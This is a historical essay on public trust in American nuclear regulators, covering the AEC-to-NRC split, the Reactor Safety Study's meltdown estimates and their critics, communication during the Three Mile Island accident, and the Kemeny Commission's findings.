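# Public trust in nuclear safety regulators after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

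## How reactor safety was regulated and promised before 1979

Nuclear safety regulators are the government agencies that license reactors, inspect them and decide which dangers the owners must guard against. Two accidents led governments to examine these agencies. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Official inquiries in both countries blamed the regulators as well as the plants' owners. This history matters beyond nuclear power because most people cannot check technical evidence about safety and have to decide whose word to take. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), where the companies that build the systems hold most of the evidence about them.

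In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American regulator, endorsed a study that estimated about one meltdown for every 20,000 years of reactor operation. Ten weeks before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC told Congress that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

### Cooling, core damage and the licence

A power reactor boils water to make steam, which drives a turbine. Walker (2004) compares it to a teakettle in *Three Mile Island*, a history that the NRC sponsored but left to its author's judgement. The heat comes from uranium atoms splitting inside thousands of thin metal fuel rods, which together form the core. In the design at Three Mile Island, the water that touches the core runs in a closed loop, under enough pressure to reach about 600 degrees Fahrenheit without boiling. It then heats the water in a second loop, where steam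 forms.

After control rods drop into a reactor's core and stop the splitting of atoms, the radioactive fragments already in the fuel keep decaying and giving off heat. This decay heat starts at up to 7 percent of the reactor's power before shutdown, enough to melt the core if no water carries it away. A loss-of-coolant accident begins when a pipe breaks or a valve sticks open and water escapes faster than the pumps replace it. If the fuel then overheats until it breaks or melts, the reactor has suffered core damage, whether or not any radiation leaves the plant.

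Designers put several barriers between the radioactive fuel and the public: metal tubes around the fuel, a steel vessel around the core, and a steel and concrete containment building around the vessel. They also installed emergency pumps that could flood the core. Engineers call this layering defence in depth. Until the mid-1960s, they expected the containment to hold even if the core melted. Then utilities ordered much larger plants, and in 1967 an expert committee advised the government that a molten core might break through. After that, the public's protection depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had much experience with.

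A utility needed a construction permit, which let it build while some technical questions remained open, and an operating licence, which let it run the finished plant. At each stage, government staff and an outside panel of reactor experts reviewed the design, and the public could contest the application at a hearing. The legal standard was "reasonable assurance" of safe operation, which is much weaker than proof. The second reactor at Three Mile Island received its construction permit in December 1969 and its operating licence in February 1978. Two local groups had objected that the evacuation plans would not work, but the licensing board rejected their case.

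### One agency with two jobs

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the jobs of licensing reactors and promoting the nuclear industry, and the agency held both for two decades. This created a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The dual role does not prove that capture happened, and the AEC's record on emergency cooling includes evidence for and against it.

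In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's testing station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long (a real one is twelve feet). Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break that had started the leak. The model differed from a real reactor in much more than size, so the test did not show that real systems would fail. The AEC's response damaged the agency. Its officials tried to keep the results from the public and hurried out interim rules in June 1971, partly to avoid slowing the licensing of new plants, but the news leaked.

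Public hearings followed, taking up 125 days and producing 22,380 pages of transcript. Opponents of nuclear power questioned the AEC's witnesses, and the hearings revealed that several of the agency's own staff and laboratory researchers doubted the interim rules. Alvin Weinberg, who directed one of those laboratories, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate computer calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. In December 1973 the commissioners tightened the rules over the industry's protests, although the staff expected some plants to lose up to 20 percent of their output. This decision suggests that the industry had not fully captured the agency. Walker concludes that the AEC often decided against the industry's wishes, but that its double role predisposed it to sympathize with the industry. He also judges that the cooling dispute contributed significantly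 to the agency's end.

By then even the AEC's leaders wanted to separate its regulatory work from its promotion of nuclear power. Its chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told a congressional committee that a split would "eliminate the appearance of regulatory and developmental conflicts". President Nixon had proposed the change mainly to organise energy supply during the oil crisis, and his administration gave little thought to regulation. President Ford signed the law in October 1974. A new energy research agency took over promotion, and the NRC took over licensing and safety when it opened in January 1975.

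Daniel Ford of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, had warned senators that the law would leave the same people in power. He was right about the staffing, since nearly all of the NRC's roughly 2,000 employees came from the AEC's regulatory side. The NRC also inherited 34 unresolved technical safety issues. By early 1979 it had listed 133 general safety tasks and marked 20 of them as potentially significant for plants that were running or close to running. It kept issuing licences in the meantime, arguing that defence in depth left enough safety margin. The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island, later considered how far the NRC had moved beyond its origins.

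### Trust, trustworthiness and support for nuclear power

William Anders, the NRC's first chairman, promised that the agency would judge the nuclear industry impartially rather than promote it as the AEC had. It is hard to establish whether the public believed him, because pollsters of the period mostly asked whether people accepted nuclear power, not whether they trusted its regulators. Walker collects three such results. In February 1956, 69 percent of Americans questioned said they had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community. In 1960, 64 percent favoured using atomic power for electricity and 6 percent opposed it. In 1974, the utility that ran Three Mile Island surveyed 1,178 Pennsylvanians and found that 55 percent approved of siting a plant in their area.

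Trust is the public's willingness to rely on a regulator's word, while trustworthiness is whether the regulator deserves that trust, which opinion polls cannot measure. In 1971 the AEC had some public trust that it would have lost if people had known about the tests in Idaho. People can also accept nuclear power without trusting its regulator. Many of the NRC's harshest early critics supported nuclear power, including an industry lawyer who reported a near-universal view among his clients that something was "seriously wrong" with the agency. A person may also believe a regulator's safety findings and still oppose a plant because of its cost or waste.

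Many people probably had no view of the regulator. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, learned in April 1979 that he would lead the inquiry into Three Mile Island. In *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, 1979), he recalled that on the way to the White House he and his wife tried to work out what the initials NRC stood for. The only NRC he knew of was the National Research Council. If a mathematician who ran a university had never heard of the agency, high support for nuclear power in a poll is weak evidence of confidence in its regulator.

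### How engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown

For years, regulators could describe a terrible accident but could not say how likely it was. In 1957 a government laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) relied on a poll of experts to estimate the likelihood, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The AEC called the probability "exceedingly low" and admitted that nobody would ever know it exactly.

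Probabilistic risk assessment was an attempt to estimate the risk of a reactor accident more reliably. No large reactor had melted down, so analysts combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, which fail often enough to count, into an estimate for the whole plant. The analyst first picks an event that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and estimates its frequency. An event tree then branches at each safety system, with one branch if the system works and another if it fails. Multiplying the starting event's frequency by the probabilities along a branch gives the frequency of that outcome. The table shows a small tree with invented numbers, in which a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and containment fails one time in 10 after the core has melted.

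| Emergency cooling | Containment | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not challenged | Core intact | 0.001 × 0.99, about 1 in 1,000 |
| Fails | Holds | Core damage, little release | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9, about 1 in 111,000 |
| Fails | Fails | Core damage, large release | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000,000 |

The two lower rows add up to one case of core damage in 100,000 reactor-years. In a full assessment, analysts repeat this calculation for every starting event they can think of and add the results to get the core damage frequency.

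The failure rate for emergency cooling comes from a second diagram, a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. Suppose that either of two pumps can cool the core and that each fails to start one time in 10. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 100, as in the table. But suppose that a common-cause failure, such as a wiring fire, also disables both pumps in one emergency out of 50. The system then fails about three times in 100, and the core damage frequency triples.

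In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a lit candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the sealant around some cables. The fire destroyed about 2,000 cables and disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling and part of another's. Other equipment kept both cores covered with water, so both supporters and opponents of nuclear power could cite the fire as evidence.

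### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ordered the first full assessment of this kind in 1972. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years at a cost of about $4 million. The AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over the project and published the result in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). The NRC acknowledges in a historical page, also titled *Reactor Safety Study*, that some AEC officials had hoped from the start that the study would prove reactors safe.

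In the executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors they expected by 1980. They thought most meltdowns would harm nobody outside the plant. They put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year across all 100 reactors, and noted that a meteor was equally likely to strike a populated area and kill as many.

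People remembered the study for comparing nuclear accidents to meteors. In *Nuclear Reactors*, a broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Jim Lehrer told viewers that the study's major finding was that the chance of a serious nuclear accident was similar to the danger from a meteor. But by the study's own figures, a meltdown of any kind was 5,000 times more likely than the accident in the comparison. The comparison also left out delayed deaths. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the study's summary gave an estimate of 170 extra cancers a year, most of them spread over a few decades.

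Critics attacked the calculations, and Representative Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings, especially about the summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed a seven-member review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group deliberately included past critics and past defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group considered the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. It could not tell whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low, but it was certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the uncertainty, which they had put at a factor of five in either direction.

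Lewis and colleagues criticised how the Reactor Safety Study team estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter a boiling-water reactor. A single rod fails about one time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion attempts. If one failure in every hundred has a cause that disables all the rods, the figure is one in a million. The team had no good evidence for choosing between these answers, so they multiplied the two and took the square root, which gives one in a billion. An ordinary average of the two gives roughly one in two million, about 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They also objected that the team had examined two reactors closely and extended the results to 98 others without widening the margin of error, and they were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added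 as little risk as the study implied.

The study had defenders who made technical arguments. Government reviewers of the 1974 draft, in a document that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has released, thought its accident probabilities were generally too pessimistic. The electricity industry's research institute replied to Lewis in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that if the results were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four. Lewis's group objected that nobody could know the error so precisely, though it did not claim that the error was larger. It also complained that the public had received the figures without a fair account of the doubt, and it called the executive summary "soothing" and a poor description of the report.

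The NRC accepted the Lewis report's criticism of the study on 18 January 1979. In a policy statement that the agency's chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the commissioners withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and agreed that outside experts had not reviewed the study adequately. They no longer considered the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident reliable, but they still supported wider use of its method where enough data existed. They also ordered their staff to enclose the Lewis report with every future copy of the study. One senior official later remembered "a chilling effect on the staff", according to an NRC history. The agency revived the method in later decades.

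The correction was unusually candid. But in 1975 the NRC had called the study "a soundly based and impressive work", and people who had been reassured by the meteor comparison had no way of knowing which judgement was better.

### What the accident record could show

Experience might seem the obvious way to settle the matter. If accidents happen independently at a steady rate, the probability of at least one is

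P = 1 − exp(−rate × reactor-years).

Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years for the largest American commercial reactors and cited a figure of 659 for American and foreign reactors of the same general type. There had been no meltdowns, but this record was too short to confirm the official rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of a meltdown was 1.5 percent in 300 reactor-years and about 3 percent in 659. If the true rate had been ten times higher, at one in 2,000, the chance of getting through 659 reactor-years without a meltdown would still have been 72 percent, compared with 97 percent at the official rate. To rule out the higher rate with 95 percent confidence, the industry would have needed about 6,000 reactor-years without a meltdown.

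For this reason, Lewis and colleagues held that the record could provide only an upper limit on the danger. Some analysts found the record more reassuring. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, compared the study with operating experience, in one version including US Navy reactors, and concluded that the core-melt estimate could not be too low. Lewis's group had already called the relevance of naval reactors questionable.

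The meltdown at Three Mile Island therefore had a 3 percent chance of happening if the study was right and a 28 percent chance if the true rate was ten times higher. This raises the odds in favor of the higher rate by a factor of about nine. But it was only one accident, and someone who had been very confident in the study could reasonably have kept some of that confidence.

Longer experience has not removed the difficulty. By 2011 the world's industry had accumulated on the order of 14,000 reactor-years, the equivalent of 400 reactors running for 35 years. At a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number over that period is 0.7, and the chance of at least one is 50 percent. The study covered only water-cooled reactors of the American types, which excludes the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. Counted by site, there were two accidents, Three Mile Island and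 Fukushima Daiichi. The chance of two or more is about 16 percent, which is too high to justify rejecting the estimate. Counted by reactor, there were four meltdowns, because three reactors melted at Fukushima, and the chance of four or more is about 0.6 percent.

| Water-cooled reactors, 14,000 reactor-years | Meltdowns | Chance of at least that many at 1 in 20,000 | Chance at 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
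| Counted by site | 2 | 16% | 86% |
| Counted by reactor | 4 | 0.6% | 46% |

Both counts have flaws. The formula assumes that accidents are independent, but one tsunami struck all three reactors at Fukushima, so counting by reactor breaks that assumption. Counting by site hides the common-cause failure that the study's critics had worried about. The last column uses the most pessimistic rate within the study's stated margin, and at that rate even four meltdowns would be unremarkable.

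People who lived near a plant were even less able to judge the official meltdown rate. Someone who spent 40 years beside a single reactor would have a 99.8 percent chance of seeing no meltdown at that rate and a 98 percent chance at a rate ten times higher, so they could not tell from experience which rate was right. They could not check the reasoning either. The full study was nearly a foot thick, and seven specialists who spent a year on it called it "inscrutable" because they had so much trouble following its calculations from start to finish. Everyone else had to rely on the summary and the NRC's assurances.

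Deeper in the volumes, Rasmussen's team reported the study's most useful finding, that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed heavily to the risk, more than the large pipe break that had dominated the hearings of 1972 and 1973. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues told the NRC that neither its research nor its regulation adequately reflected that finding. Six months later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a routine disturbance and a valve that stuck open, and the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water.

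## What the public was told during the Three Mile Island accident

The accident began at 4:00 a.m. on Wednesday 28 March 1979, in the second of the two reactors at Three Mile Island. A fault in the equipment that purified the water in the steam loop probably set it off. Pressure rose in the closed loop around the core, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve stuck open after the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

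The Kemeny Commission, formally the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), reconstructed what the operators saw. A light in the control room showed only that the controls had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the loop. The operators judged how much water the system held from the level in the pressuriser, a tank attached to the loop. That level was rising even as the reactor lost water, because steam forming in the loop was pushing water into the tank. They had been trained to avoid filling the system completely, so they cut the emergency flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

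If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve open. But more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, the printer that logged them fell more than two hours behind, and no instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam. The Commission therefore blamed poor training, confusing procedures and the design of the control room as well as the operators.

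For long periods, much of the core was above the water. The metal tubes around the fuel overheated and reacted with steam, producing at least 1,000 pounds of hydrogen. Some of the hydrogen burned inside the containment building within ten hours. The Commission estimated that the tubes had failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. Six months later, it still could not say how much fuel had melted, because nobody could inspect the core.

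### Reassurance, then advice to leave

Neither the NRC nor Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, had a plan for informing the public about an accident. The Commission found that the NRC and its predecessor had given emergency planning a low priority, partly because they did not want to raise public concern about nuclear safety.

On Wednesday the utility, Metropolitan Edison, played down the accident despite substantial evidence that it was serious. NRC staff reached the site within hours and stayed in constant contact with the company, but the agency took about two days to grasp how badly the core was damaged, so it could not correct the company's account. The reassurances continued on Thursday, including a remark, quoted by Walker, that the danger was over "for people off site". By the end of the third day Metropolitan Edison had lost its credibility with state and local officials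 and with reporters, in part because it was slow to confirm bad news.

On Friday morning, 30 March, the plant's staff deliberately vented gas from a tank into piping with a known leak, and a burst of radiation escaped. The NRC's senior managers were in Bethesda, Maryland, and their communications with the plant were too poor to give them a clear picture of conditions there. They misinterpreted the burst and recommended that the state order an evacuation. Pennsylvania's own radiation officials told Governor Richard Thornburgh that the measured levels required no protective action. The same morning, the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, advised Thornburgh that pregnant women and young children should leave.

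This disagreement came partly from confusion and partly from different views about what evidence should count. The state's radiation officials relied on the doses people were receiving, while Hendrie was worried about what the reactor might release next. At about 12:30 p.m. Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant to leave. He lifted the advice on 9 April.

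Many more people left than Governor Thornburgh had advised to go. *Technical Staff Analysis Report on Behavioral Effects* (Dohrenwend, Dohrenwend and colleagues, 1979), a study for the Kemeny Commission, estimated that 52 percent of the people within 20 miles left. Among those without a preschool child, 48 percent did. Fewer than 5 percent of those who left had gone before Friday, and about 60 percent went that day.

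The NRC sponsored a larger telephone survey in July and August 1979, which reached about 1,500 households: 450 within five miles of the plant, 350 between five and ten miles, 200 between ten and fifteen, and the rest farther out. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis review group who had become the NRC's director of research, summarised the results for the agency's licensing staff in *Research Information Letter #82* (Budnitz, 1980). He reported that about 144,000 people had evacuated, or 39 percent of the population within 15 miles. On average they travelled 100 miles and stayed away for five days.

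The two estimates differ widely. Women were over-represented in Dohrenwend and colleagues' sample and were more likely than men to leave, but weighting the sexes equally would lower that study's estimate only to about 49 percent. Even by the NRC's lower estimate, most of the people who left were not in the group Thornburgh had advised to leave. After two days of reassurance, many people evidently took his limited advice as a sign of wider danger.

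### Harold Denton and the hydrogen bubble

From Friday, the White House and Thornburgh divided the job of informing the public. Harold Denton, who directed the NRC's reactor office, would make all statements from the site about the plant's condition. The governor's office would handle evacuation, and the White House would coordinate comment on federal relief.

Some of the officials who spoke before Denton lacked the expertise to explain what was happening and seemed cut off from colleagues who had it, while others used jargon that reporters could not follow. Denton was a senior reactor official, he was at the plant, and a White House telephone line connected him to NRC headquarters and the governor's office. The Commission said that communications began to improve when he arrived.

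It is less clear how far the public believed Denton. Walker's book includes a photograph of students with a letter they wrote to him, which suggests that he had become a familiar figure. But Dohrenwend and colleagues asked residents about their trust in "federal officials" as a group, so we cannot tell from their results whether people made an exception for him.

Relying on one spokesman also had drawbacks. Officials told other potential sources not to give out information, which reduced the confusion but prevented reporters from checking one account against another. Nobody was responsible for collecting and publishing the radiation readings from outside the plant. On Saturday the director of the state's emergency agency was no longer included in the governor's briefings, and county and local civil defence officials then had to learn about the reactor mainly from the news.

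The NRC made its most alarming mistake despite Denton's appointment. Some of the hydrogen from the damaged core had formed a bubble at the top of the reactor vessel. Hydrogen cannot burn without oxygen, but on Friday and Saturday some NRC officials wrongly concluded that radiation was splitting the cooling water and would soon release enough oxygen for a fire or an explosion. An employee of Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, and several of the NRC's own staff had the correct answer, but the agency relied on other advice. Hendrie held a press conference on Saturday, and the commissioners began working on new evacuation recommendations. Officials hurriedly drew up plans for evacuating people within 10 and 20 miles, because the existing plans extended only five miles.

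On Sunday 1 April, the day President Carter toured the control room, experts at several national laboratories and two other reactor manufacturers told the NRC that enough oxygen could not form. Their advice ended the fear inside the agency, but the NRC was slow to confirm the good news publicly. Babcock & Wilcox had decided not to comment during the first days of the accident, even when its officials believed others were giving the public false information.

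Within five days, the company had understated the danger and the regulator had overstated it, and outsiders had no way of knowing which account to discount or by how much.

### Confusion without a cover-up

President Carter asked the Kemeny Commission whether officials and the press had respected the public's right to information. The commission concluded that they had served the public poorly, but found no "systematic attempt at a 'cover-up'" by the sources of information. Many of the officials who misled the public were confused about the facts or disagreed with one another.

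The Commission found no organised deception by officials, but that does not mean they were candid. It also found that the utility had tried to minimise the accident on the first day and that the public never received a full account of the estimated damage to the core. Residents listening to the radio could not tell whether an official was hiding information or did not have it.

Before the accident, Metropolitan Edison disclosed some of the reactor's problems in weekly press releases while insisting that the plant was safe overall. Local reporters often did not understand this information and did not pursue it. The disclosures were of little use to the public because nobody independent of the company explained what the problems meant.

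The Commission criticised the press less than many people had expected. Its staff found that news organisations had quoted more reassuring statements than alarming ones about the state of the accident. A survey of 42 newspapers found that most had covered the events much as the wire services and television networks did, although a few had used frightening headlines and pictures. Reporting on radiation was much worse. Many reporters had no scientific background, and some of their stories about the releases were too garbled to be useful. Reporters also had trouble with statements about the probability of a meltdown or an explosion, particularly when the experts themselves were unsure of it.

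### The estimate of 0.7 deaths

Very little of the most dangerous material escaped. The Commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine reached the environment, while about 7.5 million curies stayed in the reactor's cooling loop. Much larger amounts of chemically inert gases also escaped. The average dose to people within five miles was at most about 10 percent of what they received from natural sources in a year, and for the whole population within 50 miles it was less than 1 percent.

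The Commission used such doses to project an average of 0.7 cancer deaths among the roughly 2 million people who lived within 50 miles, an additional risk of about one in three million for each person. The chance of no such deaths was exp(−0.7), or about 50 percent. There was a 35 percent chance of exactly one death and a 12 percent chance of two, and the Commission considered it practically certain that there would be fewer than five.

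The figure depends on extrapolating from the known effects of higher doses, because scientists did not know the effects of doses this low. They disagreed about how to extrapolate, and nobody could test their assumptions directly. The Commission tried several estimates, and all of them implied fewer than 10 deaths.

No one could later confirm the projection by counting deaths either. The Commission expected about 325,000 of the same 2 million people to die of cancer from other causes, give or take about 1,000, so a handful of extra deaths would be undetectable. Residents could check whether a meltdown or an explosion had followed the official warnings, but they would always have to take the health estimate on trust.

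The estimate also lost some of its meaning when officials simplified it. Perham (1980), in *EPA's Role At Three Mile Island*, an article in the Environmental Protection Agency's magazine, reported that a separate analysis by several federal agencies had found too little radiation to cause "even one additional cancer death". An average of 0.7 deaths means there is about an even chance of at least one, but the quoted phrase sounds like a promise that nobody would die.

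The Commission found that the accident's main health effect was mental stress, which it called severe but short-lived. It said NRC officials had added to this stress between Friday and Sunday through the mistaken evacuation advice and the hydrogen scare.

Dohrenwend and colleagues had measured this stress with 26 questions about symptoms such as hopelessness, sudden fear and trouble concentrating. They counted people as severely demoralised if they scored above the average for clients of the same sex at community mental health centres. In April, 26 percent of the household heads they sampled met this threshold, compared with 15 percent or fewer in later months. They inferred that the accident had caused severe demoralisation in perhaps 10 percent of household heads. Only 50 people answered in April, so the true share that month could easily have been 12 points higher or lower. The quick recovery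 fits other research on people in disasters, but workers at the plant still showed raised levels of demoralisation in September, when the study ended.

### Trust in officials and support for nuclear power

National support for nuclear power barely moved after the accident. According to Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a Harris poll in October 1978 found that people opposed a nuclear plant in their own community by 56 percent to 35 percent. CBS News and the New York Times repeated the question shortly after the accident and got almost the same result. Opinion had already turned by then, which may partly explain the mild reaction. In another national poll, in May 1979, 36 percent of people called themselves supporters of nuclear power, 26 percent opponents, and 38 percent were undecided.

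None of these questions measured trust in the regulator. Dohrenwend and colleagues came closer, because they asked residents within 20 miles of the plant about trust separately from their views on nuclear power. They asked, "Do you trust the federal government regarding the safety of nuclear energy?" and then asked the same about utility companies. They also asked whether state and federal officials had given truthful information during the crisis, and whether federal officials had been truthful about the radiation dangers. The researchers scored each answer 1 for trust, 2 for uncertainty or 3 for distrust, and averaged the four scores.

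Residents leaned strongly towards distrust in April. Average distrust had fallen by May, but residents still leaned towards distrust in July and August. The size of the fall is uncertain because the samples were small in April (50 household heads) and May (54), and the survey method changed from post to telephone for the summer sample of 380. The researchers had no survey from before the accident, but they also questioned mothers of preschool children in Wilkes-Barre, about 90 miles away. Mothers near Three Mile Island were significantly more distrustful, which suggests that the accident caused at least some of the distrust.

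| Survey | People questioned | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, October 1978 | National sample | Support for a local plant | 56% opposed, 35% in favour |
| CBS News and the New York Times, shortly after the accident | National sample | Support for a local plant | Almost no change |
| National poll, May 1979 | National sample | Support for nuclear power | 36% supporters, 26% opponents, 38% undecided |
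| Dohrenwend and colleagues, April to August 1979 | 50, 54 and 380 household heads within 20 miles | Trust in officials and utilities | More distrust than trust throughout |
| NRC-sponsored survey, July and August 1979 | About 1,500 households, most within 15 miles | Evacuation, costs, sources of information and attitudes | 39% left the area within 15 miles |

Residents became less worried about their health over the same months. On a similar scale from 1 to 3, where 3 meant a strong sense of threat, the average fell from 1.85 in April to 1.68. Apparently, many people came to believe that the accident had not harmed them but still did not believe the officials who had told them so.

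Workers at Three Mile Island distrusted federal and state authorities much as their neighbours did, but they generally trusted the utilities. Seventy-three percent said their employer kept them fully informed about the risks of their job. They knew the plant and the people who ran it, which may have given them better grounds for trust, but they also depended on the company for their living.

Trust in the authorities and acceptance of nuclear power remained separate after 1979. *Risk cognition and the public* surveyed people within 50 miles of the plant in 1979, 1980 and 1982. Most respondents expected one or two more accidents like Three Mile Island in their lifetimes, but they wanted nuclear plants to keep running, with better safeguards. They also thought the government and the utilities were continuing to lose the public's trust. Some residents acted on their distrust in early 1980, when,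 as Perham reports, the White House received several requests to put an independent agency in charge of measuring radiation around the plant.

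## The Kemeny Commission and its judgement of the regulator

President Carter set up the Kemeny Commission on 11 April 1979, two days after Governor Thornburgh lifted his advice to leave the area. He wanted an inquiry independent of the government agencies involved and gave it six months. On 30 October the Commission reported that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not provide an acceptable level of safety. It also blamed the utility and the reactor's supplier, but its most drastic proposal was to replace the five-member body that ran the NRC with a single administrator from outside the agency.

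### Members and methods

Carter's order barred full-time employees of the executive branch from serving on the commission. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island lists 12 members, including the governor of Arizona, the president of the steelworkers' union, the president of the National Audubon Society (a conservation group), a former head of Texas Instruments, a physician, a sociologist and a lawyer. Another member, Anne Trunk, lived in Middletown, near the plant. Kemeny wrote in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine that the commission was one of the most diverse groups he had ever worked with.

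Thomas Pigford, who chaired the nuclear engineering department at the University of California, Berkeley, knew the technology well, but other commissioners had to learn it. Carolyn Lewis, who taught journalism at Columbia University, told the joint hearing published as the U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980) that she had started with no knowledge of nuclear power. She had imagined a clean, well-kept technology, but at the undamaged reactor on Three Mile Island she found large pipes with rags around them and floor markings warning of contaminated water.

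In May 1979 Congress gave the Commission the power to issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. It had more than 60 full-time staff, including engineers, physicians, sociologists and journalists, some of them on loan from government agencies. The staff took more than 150 depositions and wrote more than 30 supporting reports, and the members held 12 days of public hearings. The Commission promised all its material, enough to fill about 300 feet of shelves, to the National Archives. Few citizens would read these papers, but the industry and its opponents could both search them for mistakes, for opposite reasons.

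The schedule weakened this safeguard. In a separate statement printed with the Commission's report, Pigford complained that some staff reports were unfinished and that members had had little chance to review the others.

The Commission also stated the limits of its work. It had studied one accident at one plant and had not investigated the whole industry, the disposal of radioactive waste or the risks of other energy sources. It took no position on whether the country should continue with nuclear power. Its staff calculated that the containment building and the rock beneath it would probably have held back most of the radioactivity even if the core had melted through the reactor vessel. The Commission explained that this calculation left out further operator errors and weak points where pipes and cables passed through the walls, and that the result applied only to this plant. The summary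 of the *Reactor Safety Study* had not given the public a comparable account of the study's uncertainties.

### The case against the NRC

The Commission concluded that the basic problems lay with people and organisations, because the equipment would have kept the accident minor if the operators had left it alone. In its view, after years of operation without any evidence of harm to the public, a belief that reactors were safe enough had become a conviction. Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, used the word "mindset" five times in ten minutes of testimony. He explained that his colleagues had thought of the operator as "a force for good" and had not considered that operators might make matters worse, so leaving operators out of a safety analysis seemed cautious.

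The NRC showed the same confidence in its approach to evacuation planning. It required a utility to plan only for a "low population zone", the area in which a person would receive at least 25,000 millirems of radiation during a very serious hypothetical accident. At Three Mile Island this zone extended two miles. The Commission estimated that the highest dose to anyone outside the plant was 70 millirems, less than a three-hundredth of the threshold, yet NRC officials considered evacuating people up to 20 miles away during the accident.

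Regulators had also concentrated on the worst equipment failure they could imagine, a break in a huge cooling pipe. Automatic equipment has to respond to such a break because operators have no time to act, whereas a small leak develops slowly enough for them to help or do damage. When the utility applied for its licence, it told the NRC that hydrogen would not build up significantly in the containment for weeks after a large break, and the NRC agreed. The actual accident involved a small leak, and hydrogen burned in the containment within ten hours. Pigford objected that an analysis of any break, large or small, would predict plenty of hydrogen if it assumed that operators cut the emergency water as far as these operators did. His technical point is fair, but it supports the Commission's wider complaint that analysts had paid too little attention to what operators might do.

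The *Reactor Safety Study* had already warned the NRC about small leaks, but the NRC had not used the study systematically to review designs. The Commission also wrote that, by the study's figures, an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had run. This is hard to reconcile with the study's overall rate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, which gives a 2 percent chance of a meltdown in 400. The Commission was presumably counting all leaks of this kind, including those that would not have melted the core.

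The commission's charge that the NRC and the industry mistook compliance for safety rested on firmer evidence. The NRC concentrated its reviews on equipment labelled "safety-related" and exempted everything else from most requirements. The relief valve that stuck open lacked the label because a second valve, the block valve, could stop the leak, and the block valve lacked it because the relief valve was in front of it. The utility's training also met the NRC's standard but left the operators unprepared for the accident. Operators at Three Mile Island had scored above the national average in NRC examinations, but a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass.

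Pigford thought the Commission had misread the problem of labels. He argued that the real failure was in the safety analyses, which ignored how often unlabelled equipment might set off an emergency and how easily operators could defeat the systems meant to deal with it. He did agree that the NRC encouraged companies merely to comply, which he attributed to its many technically unreasonable rules.

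The NRC could also postpone a difficult question by calling it "generic", meaning that it affected many plants. A utility could then receive a licence without resolving it. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside expert panel that reviewed applications, recommended more study of several possible accidents before the second reactor at Three Mile Island entered commercial service. The NRC's staff classed the issue as generic, and the reactor received its operating licence in 1978 with the issue unresolved.

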